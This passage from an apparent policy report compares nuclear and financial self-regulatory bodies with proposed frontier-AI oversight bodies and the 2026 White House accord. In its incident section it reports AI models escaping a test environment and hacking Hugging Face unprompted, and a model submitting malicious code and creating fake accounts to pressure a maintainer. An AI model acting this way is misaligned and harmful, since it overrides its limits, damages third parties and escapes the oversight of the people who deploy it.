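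A weak law can also forestall a strong one. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June.

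Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing it could delay stronger regulation. The first point seems right, at least if the new test replaced the power Commerce used in June, when it did not have to show that 50 people were in imminent danger. The second is a guess about politics, but the PVC agreement gives it some support, since a binding limit on lead took more than 20 years.

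A common fear in the industry is that a voluntary system will become mandatory. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that companies still had this worry about the June order. The electric grid provides a precedent. FERC was able to make grid standards binding within two years of the 2005 law because NERC had already written them. Companies may accept this outcome because they will have helped write the rules that become law.

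The training of nuclear plant staff shows that an industry body can delay regulation and then supply much of its content. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training. INPO was already building its accreditation program, and in 1985 the NRC endorsed that program in a policy statement instead of writing binding rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted mandatory requirements. The NRC issued a training rule in 1993, 11 years after Congress's instruction. The rule drew heavily on INPO's approach, which probably made it better.

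AI developers release new models every few months, so a delay of that length would matter far more. Thomas expects that an AI body under no pressure would write one set of rules, enough to satisfy its statute, and then stop. He would let the supervising agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date and impose its own if the industry's response was inadequate. FERC can demand such a rule from NERC but cannot impose its own.

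## The bodies proposed for frontier AI and how they would work

AI developers began with voluntary promises. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had promised to let outside experts help test their models before release, protect unreleased models from theft and share information about risks. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

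Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average company earned only a little over half of the available points. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some of those 11 may have had excellent security that they chose not to disclose, but outsiders had no way to know.

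Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities, supports safety research and gives its members a channel for warning one another about vulnerabilities and threats, similar to INPO's exchange of event reports. But the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members as INPO does, and it can't fine a company or delay a release. In April 2026, Thomas proposed that a new federal agency recognize the Forum as an official SRO, which would have given it powers of this kind.

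### Certifiers that developers choose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept outside inspection. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would compete for developers' business. A developer that opted in would have to meet its certifier's standards and pass an annual audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew its approval.

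Competing certifiers have an incentive to be lenient. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer that used that certifier would lose its protection. This would create by law the shared fate that nuclear operators already had. Thomas objects that Ball also wants certifiers for specialized parts of the industry, whose members might be too few to put much pressure on one another. The commission might also hesitate to punish several careful companies for the failings of one.

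The reward for certification, protection from lawsuits, is weakest for the worst accidents. Suppose a developer worth 500 faces a 1% yearly chance that someone will use its model to do 5,000 of damage. The victims can't collect more than the developer has, so its expected loss from lawsuits is 5 a year instead of 50. Protection is therefore worth at most 5 a year to the developer, and a certifier whose demands cost more than that would attract nobody.

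Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, including in cases like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment. He recommends regulating whole companies instead of individual models, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly.

### A compulsory body with a supervisor

Thomas proposes that Congress require every developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to join one supervised SRO. Only a handful of models met that threshold in July 2026. The supervising agency would adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas doesn't trust the SRO with this decision because established companies would want to set the threshold to their own advantage.

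Thomas's April version gave each company a seat on the board. By July he preferred that the companies elect a smaller group of industry members, with two or three more independent members than industry ones. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups. Thomas expects this rule to select people the industry respects, but it would also let the industry members block any candidate they considered too strict.

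The SRO's staff would audit a developer's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. They would also test models the company uses only internally, which closes the kind of gap that hid Madoff's fraud from FINRA's examiners. The SRO could require the companies' safety officers to hold a license before they sign off on important evaluations. This is one of the better details in the plan, because taking away one employee's license would be much less disruptive than expelling a leading AI company.

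Thomas would fund the SRO through a levy on companies that sell computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any single developer, although some of the largest sellers, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

Most of this needs a new law, but Thomas thinks the president could start without one by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act. The government could then buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. Losing federal contracts would hurt some developers, but it probably wouldn't be enough to make companies that earn most of their money elsewhere comply.

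### The plans from Google and the Treasury

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in June 2026. Google named NERC and FINRA as models, along with state bar associations and the American Medical Association. The medical association is an odd choice, since doctors don't have to join it and state boards license them.

FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before a model's release, according to Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

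Three weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for a standards body that would test the models itself. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that developers would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and that it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if it found major risks. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE. Grid standards also went from voluntary to compulsory, but that took NERC 39 years, and Hassabis wanted the standards body running by the end of 2026.

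Much less is known about the Treasury plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, relies on anonymous sources. They said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it in July, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks, a larger role in setting standards.

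Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) suggests that one reason to choose the SEC is that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to oversee SROs. That claim is wrong, because FERC has such authority over NERC. Thomas adds that the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would turn part of CAISI into the supervising agency and keep it in the Commerce Department.

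The table compares Ball's licensed certifiers, Thomas's supervised SRO in its July version, Google's FARO, Hassabis's Standards Body and the plan Bessent helped develop.

| | Licensed certifiers | Supervised SRO | FARO | Standards Body | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Developers that opt in | All frontier developers, by law | Frontier developers, with voluntary audits | Frontier developers, voluntary at first | Unclear |
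| **Board** | Each certifier has its own, independent of industry | Independent majority, plus elected industry members | Independent and industry members | Independent experts, open-source representatives and probably companies | Unclear |
| **Who writes the rules** | Each certifier | The SRO, with the supervisor's approval | FARO | The body, working with agencies and national laboratories | AI and Wall Street firms have a part |
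| **Who tests** | The certifiers | The SRO's staff | Outside auditors | The body | Unclear |
| **Sanctions** | Loss of protection from lawsuits | Extra tests or monitoring; the supervisor can fine or suspend | Little detail | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Unclear |
| **Funding** | Presumably developers' fees | Levy on computing power | Industry | Leading developers | Unclear |
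| **Supervisor** | Licensing commission | Expanded CAISI | A federal agency | Federal government | SEC |

Sanctions are the weakest part of most of these plans. Thomas complains that earlier proposals for a supervised body didn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer disputed or defied a ruling. Hassabis's proposed ban on releasing models that fail the tests would be a strong sanction, but it would require a law or another government order. It also wouldn't cover a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release.

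### From a federal plan to SAFA

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, a body like this seemed likely. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing before release and a single American system, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also praised Hassabis's plan. The government had just restricted Anthropic's newest models and pressed OpenAI to change one of its own before release, so the companies had a practical reason to prefer a predictable body to more unexpected government interventions.

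The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which draws on The Information's reporting. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a longer summary of that reporting on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes the lack of support to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

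The three companies therefore went ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI has said publicly that it hopes to advance common standards with other frontier developers, according to 李. The name SAFA, the timing and all of the following tasks come from people whom The Information did not name:

- supporting tests of models by outside organizations before release
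- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and the firms they work for

These are sensible tasks, and the rules on reporting incidents could give AI developers something like the event reports that INPO circulates. But Stan found no account of SAFA's enforcement powers. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing and wanted SAFA to add its own. The group had not settled membership either. It did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

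Candidates under discussion to lead SAFA included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. The AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Some of the five had not yet been formally approached. A well-known leader might help SAFA reach chief executives, but SAFA so far has no arrangement comparable to INPO's, whose president could report a utility's failings to its board, its insurer and the NRC.

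According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was skeptical of the effort and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organization. The Forum's founders are a fair example, since three of the four are now setting up SAFA to do things they could have asked the Forum to do.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, five days after The Information's story, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and Nvidia signed despite Zuckerberg's and Huang's earlier opposition to regulation. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories.

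The accord describes four layers of control for a company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
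4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and hears directly from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

Banks organize their risk controls in much the same way. The fourth layer addresses a problem INPO had at Peach Bottom, where it got little response until it bypassed the managers and went to the board. But an AI company can choose its own auditor, whereas INPO decided who evaluated a plant.

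The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, and that Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but saw open questions.

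Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the Treasury Department, was less impressed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use the word "will" just once, when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin finds the text less detailed than the 2023 commitments and argues that it leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, so it has to weigh every dollar spent on safety against one that might bring in customers.

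Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It began work in October by telling developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton knows SROs well because he supervised one, FINRA, as SEC chairman from 2017 to 2020. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, raises the possibility that Clayton will let the industry set up an SRO, which could give SAFA some official standing.

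The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

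These dates are more useful than the accord's original wording because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the internal standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. Each company will also set its own standards, so it could choose easy ones, hire a friendly auditor and pass. SAFA's plans for common standards and certified auditors would help if all six companies accepted them, but only three are behind SAFA.

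### An SRO or a government agency

Supporters of an SRO argue first that it could afford to hire good AI engineers. Thomas estimates that each costs about $1 million a year, while most federal pay scales stop at around $200,000. Employing 100 of them would cost $100 million a year, which is close to INPO's entire budget but little for companies that spend tens of billions on computing. Congress could exempt an agency from the pay limits, and it already lets the SEC pay more than most agencies do. Thomas doubts, probably rightly, that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million.

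Another argument for an SRO is that it would have easier access to experts. Much of what an inspector needs to know about training a frontier model is secret or unwritten, and known only to the people who do it. An SRO could borrow these people from its members for its technical committees, as INPO borrows engineers for its evaluation teams. A government agency could consult them too, but would find it harder to involve them in its daily work.

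Speed is a weaker argument for an AI self-regulatory body than it first appears. In his April article, Thomas expects such a body to get major rules approved in months and to change its tests immediately, with the supervisor able to object afterward. The immediate changes are realistic, since FINRA already makes minor changes this way. But FINRA took 32 months to bring its rule on high-risk brokerages into force, and a cold-weather standard for the electric grid took 12 years. Having fewer members to consult should help an AI body move faster, although each member would have far more to lose from a rule.

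The newest argument for an SRO is that the president would have less control over it than over a new agency. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new AI agency would answer to whoever was in the White House. Under Thomas's proposal, the SRO's board members would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A president could still interfere through the supervising agency, which could veto new board members, reject the budget and impose its own rule when the SRO's response was inadequate. That would at least take longer, and be more public, than the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

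Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body like FINRA could work but think its supporters have not answered the hardest questions. Nguyen and one co-author are at the Council on Foreign Relations, and the third, Elham Tabassi, directs the AI program at the Brookings Institution. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public governors are supposed to prevent this, but Nguyen and colleagues cite worries that such governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

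They propose separating three functions that FINRA and most of the AI plans combine. One organization would define "safe" without taking money from AI companies. The industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, and evaluations would be kept separate from both. This would address the conflict of interest better than Thomas's levy, but the organization that defines "safe" would still need funding. If Congress provided it, the pay problem would return in the part of the system that most needs good engineers.

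Nguyen and colleagues also raise problems that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. Allies in Europe and Asia may not accept a company-funded American body as the judge of international standards. An evaluator can examine only what it is allowed to see, which today depends on each developer's consent for each release. A law could guarantee access equally well for an agency or an SRO. An agency has the advantage in handling secrets because it already has staff with clearances and rules for classified material.

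Some of the largest companies want the government to do at least part of the regulating. Amodei suggested in June that AI regulation could follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, as SiliconANGLE notes. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argued the same month that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, building on standards the industry has already developed.

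Hashim and colleagues report that two of the three bills before Congress in December would leave testing to independent organizations, which is fairly close to Ball's proposal for certifiers. The proposals differ more over who sets the standards. The SAFE AI Act would give that job to the government, whereas Thomas would let developers elect some of the people who do it.

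## Shared reputation and commercial rivalry among AI developers

People often attribute INPO's success to two features of the nuclear industry: one operator's accident hurt all the others, and most utilities did not compete for customers. Economists have tested both explanations using evidence from that industry. AI developers do compete, and it is unclear how much one developer's accident hurts the rest.

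### What Three Mile Island cost other utilities

To measure the shared damage, economists used event studies, which compare a company's share price after an event with how the share would normally have moved. The unexpected part, or abnormal return, is

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m),$$

where $R$ is the return on the share, $R_m$ is the return on the whole market, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose $\alpha$ is zero and a utility's shares usually gain 0.35% when the market gains 1%. If the market gains 2% in a week and the shares lose 1.3%, the abnormal return is −2%.

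*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studied 83 utilities. According to the summary in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005), the average utility had lost 4% five weeks after the accident. The loss was 6.6% for utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity and 6.9% for those with reactors from the company that built the one at Three Mile Island.

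A 4% loss is small for one company, but if the 83 utilities had been the same size, their combined loss would have been 3.3 times the value of one of them. General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, could lose at most its whole value, so other utilities' shareholders probably lost more from the accident than its shareholders did in those five weeks.

Aktar also examined 88 utilities over the first four trading days. Utilities lost about a further 0.5% for each additional 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity. Those already in trouble with the NRC lost another 2.6%, and those building reactors lost another 1.4%. Investors seem to have expected the government to tighten regulation, and David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell report that the NRC did increase its inspections and require more detailed reports of abnormal events.

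*The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that lenders also reacted, demanding higher returns from utilities in general, including those without reactors, and even higher returns from nuclear ones. The Energy Information Administration's *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* estimates that money invested in the average nuclear utility the day before the accident lost 10% relative to money in a non-nuclear one. It attributes the loss partly to later events, such as the 1980 discovery that cleaning up after such an accident could cost over $1 billion.

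One study disagrees. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, compared the 60 weeks before the accident with the 60 weeks after it. They found a negligible effect on other utilities, with or without reactors, while the owner's shares fell persistently. But their long window could easily hide a loss of 4% to 7%. After the accident, the weekly returns of their nuclear group had a standard deviation of 2.1%, which over 60 weeks adds up to about

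$$2.1\% \times \sqrt{60} \approx 16\%.$$

The paper's own figures also show that returns became almost twice as variable for both groups of utilities. The evidence for a shared loss in the first weeks is fairly good, but it is less clear that the loss lasted.

Even a foreign accident could hurt American operators. Aktar estimates that shares in American utilities lost 2.1% in the three trading days after news of Chernobyl, although the Soviet reactor had a very different design. Utilities with no nuclear plants lost almost nothing.

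### Competition between nuclear plants

From the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those that stayed under price regulation. Suppose that unplanned events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the first group and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the second. The national trend would explain a fall of 0.2, and the sale would get credit for the other 0.2. (These numbers are made up.)

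In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) reports that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses for workers. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The plants also produced more electricity, which one might expect to create more opportunities for accidents.

Hausman's explanation is that a competitive plant loses money whenever it stops. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour loses $720,000 each day it is shut. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about shutdowns.

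Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that competition made reactors more dangerous, though it may not have made them safer.

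This weakens the claim that rivalry defeats peer review, since INPO kept evaluating the plants after they began to compete. It does not refute the claim, because Hausman measured safety, not how openly companies shared their problems. The rivalry was also unusual because electricity is the same whichever reactor produces it, and an operator does not lose customers by telling a competitor how it fixed a pump.

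A reactor owner makes money by avoiding the faults that shut a plant down, but an AI developer often loses customers by delaying a product to test it. Competition may therefore push AI developers to test less, even if they and reactor owners care equally about profit.

Hausman's result also depends on the NRC's power to close unsafe plants. She warns that it might not hold if safety rules became less strict, or if a plant was about to close anyway and its owner had no future profits to protect. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, and a struggling developer might well release a risky model.

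### Who paid for the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the institute's setup was partly to blame.

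Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but the incident caused no obvious harm to OpenAI or Google. It does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much either, since the company filed to sell shares to the public in October, the month the institute published its findings.

An intrusion the same month at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, had wider effects. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The models had broken out of an internal test environment and chosen the target themselves. Most of the immediate criticism targeted OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive called for the release of full details and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake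 of OpenAI attack* (2026).

But some of the anger spread to Anthropic. Platformer reports that Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. OpenAI's accident gave supporters of open models an argument against both companies. Members of Congress responded with bills that would restrict other developers too.

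Anthropic warns investors in its share filing that a serious safety incident "involving any frontier AI" could hurt the company even if its own models do no harm, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, so the warning does not show how large Anthropic thinks the damage would be.

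Americans are uneasy about AI as a whole. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held that view. In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But neither poll shows that the July incidents caused the unease, or that people would stop using one company's product because of another's mistake.

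An event study like those of the utilities would be difficult because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July and Google's share price depends mostly on its other businesses. The evidence so far suggests that AI developers share political damage but not much commercial damage. New laws might cost every other developer something like the 50 in the ten-firm example, but some would recover part of it by winning customers from the company that had the accident.

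### What rivals tell one another

AI developers cooperate on safety to some extent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with dangerous requests, such as requests about biological weapons, more readily than Claude did. Anthropic also judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models on many tests.

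The exercise shows that direct competitors can criticize each other in public without a law or a disaster forcing them to. But it was much narrower than an INPO evaluation. The two companies tested models that were already on sale, so they could not stop a dangerous release. They did not inspect each other's security, training methods or internal use of AI, and neither could make the other fix anything.

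Their rivalry continued during the exercise. WIRED reported on August 1, 2025, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking terms of service that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. This is encouraging because it means a company can separate safety testing from the rest of its relationship with a rival, but access that a competitor can withdraw at any time is a weak basis for an industry body.

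After the Hugging Face intrusion, outsiders wanted information that only OpenAI had. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI should share far more about the case and that companies should reveal more about how they use AI internally. Hugging Face soon published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI's own update at the time had seven bullet points and a promise of more, according to Fortune (2026).

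By late August, OpenAI had revealed that unauthorized message boards were central to the breach (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). That took five weeks, a respectable time for a complicated investigation. By comparison, the operators at Three Mile Island had still not learned about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse 18 months after it happened. But OpenAI decided what to release and when, whereas INPO collects event reports from all its members. Any rival that had seen similar behavior in its own tests had no duty to report it.

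### Promises that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that guarantee in February 2026, which Mark Thomas blames on competition. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company "didn't really feel" that it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

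In its revised policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. The company has a point, since a pause by one developer might give the lead to a less careful one. This argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety or competition mattered more.

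OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it updated its safety policy to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Policies like these could lower standards step by step. If one developer loosens its safeguards, a second can loosen its own in response, which gives a third a reason to do the same. Each could truthfully say it was reacting to the others. An industry body could interrupt this by checking what each company actually does, so that companies wouldn't have to rely on suspicions about their rivals.

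Rival chief executives seemed to want something of this kind in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint body before Amodei spoke, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

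A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, just as each firm in the ten-firm example preferred a world in which all ten spent on safety. Dropping a promise to pause in February and calling for a slowdown in September can therefore be consistent. A public call also requires little of the company making it. None of the four executives is reported to have offered to slow his own company first, and antitrust law may limit what they can agree among themselves.

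Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called warnings about AI risks irresponsible, and Donald Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes". Nuclear operators agreed much more easily that they had a problem, because a reactor in their industry had just melted down.

### Whether it takes a disaster

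Most of the bodies and rules in the earlier chapters followed a disaster, although some took years to arrive.

| Body or rules | Preceding disaster | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | 9 months |
| NERC, with voluntary rules | Northeast blackout, November 1965 | 2 years 7 months |
| Enforceable grid rules | Blackout of August 2003 | 3 years 10 months |
| WANO | Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 3 years |
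| Responsible Care | Bhopal, December 1984 | About 4 years |

A disaster does not guarantee a strong self-regulatory body. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the presidential commission wanted an equivalent of INPO that was independent of the industry's main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

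Good ideas for regulation can come before a crisis. NERC wanted mandatory grid rules before the 2003 blackout, but only the blackout brought enough political support to pass a law. AI has reached a similar stage. Thomas published his plan in April 2026 and Google published its white paper on FARO in June, both before the Hugging Face intrusion. Hassabis made his own proposal in July. Interest in Congress grew after the intrusion, but the executive order to create an AI body still failed to win enough support within the administration.

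OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" to the world, but it was a much weaker warning than Three Mile Island. Neither event killed anyone, but Three Mile Island ruined a reactor, and within six weeks General Public Utilities told its shareholders that it faced bankruptcy without government help. Chen and colleagues put the cleanup cost at $975 million. Every utility executive could imagine the same happening to his own company. A presidential commission then investigated the accident and told the industry what it expected. OpenAI suffered no comparable damage and largely investigated the intrusion itself.

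A compulsory AI body therefore seems unlikely unless there is a worse accident or a government acts without one. Waiting for such an accident would be a poor plan. The nuclear industry was lucky that the containment held in the accident that taught it to regulate itself. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, a great many people might die before anyone could set up a body to prevent it.

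A voluntary body can still be useful before then. If SAFA writes workable standards for testing and incident reports now, Congress could have them made binding soon after an accident, as happened with NERC's grid standards. Without them, Congress might pass whatever was quickest to draft.

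## Measuring safety so that firms can be compared

A grade of 4 from INPO could embarrass a utility's chief executive only because peers agreed on what a 4 meant. Before companies can use a number to reward or shame one another, they have to agree on what to count, what to divide the count by, how to ensure honest reporting and how the number relates to the disaster they fear. Nuclear operators have had more than 40 years to work on this, and their count of emergency shutdowns is a good model for AI developers.

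### Counting emergency shutdowns

A *scram* is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, either by automatic equipment or by its operators. Each one disturbs the plant and puts demands on its safety systems, so fewer scrams mean fewer chances for a small problem to become an accident. The NRC counts unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, the hours in which the reactor sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The definition appears in NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, developed with NRC staff, utilities and INPO:

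$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{unplanned scrams in the last four quarters}}{\text{critical hours in the last four quarters}} \times 7{,}000.$$

The scram rate is the number of scrams per 7,000 critical hours, which is how long a reactor runs in a year if it is available about 80% of the time. In the guideline's example, a reactor had six scrams in 8,183 critical hours, a rate of 5.1. Three quarters earlier, it had two in 7,456 hours, a rate of 1.9. The NRC may step up its inspections when the rate exceeds 3, and it considers a rate above 25 unacceptable. It shows no rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because one scram in 500 hours would produce an alarming rate of 14.

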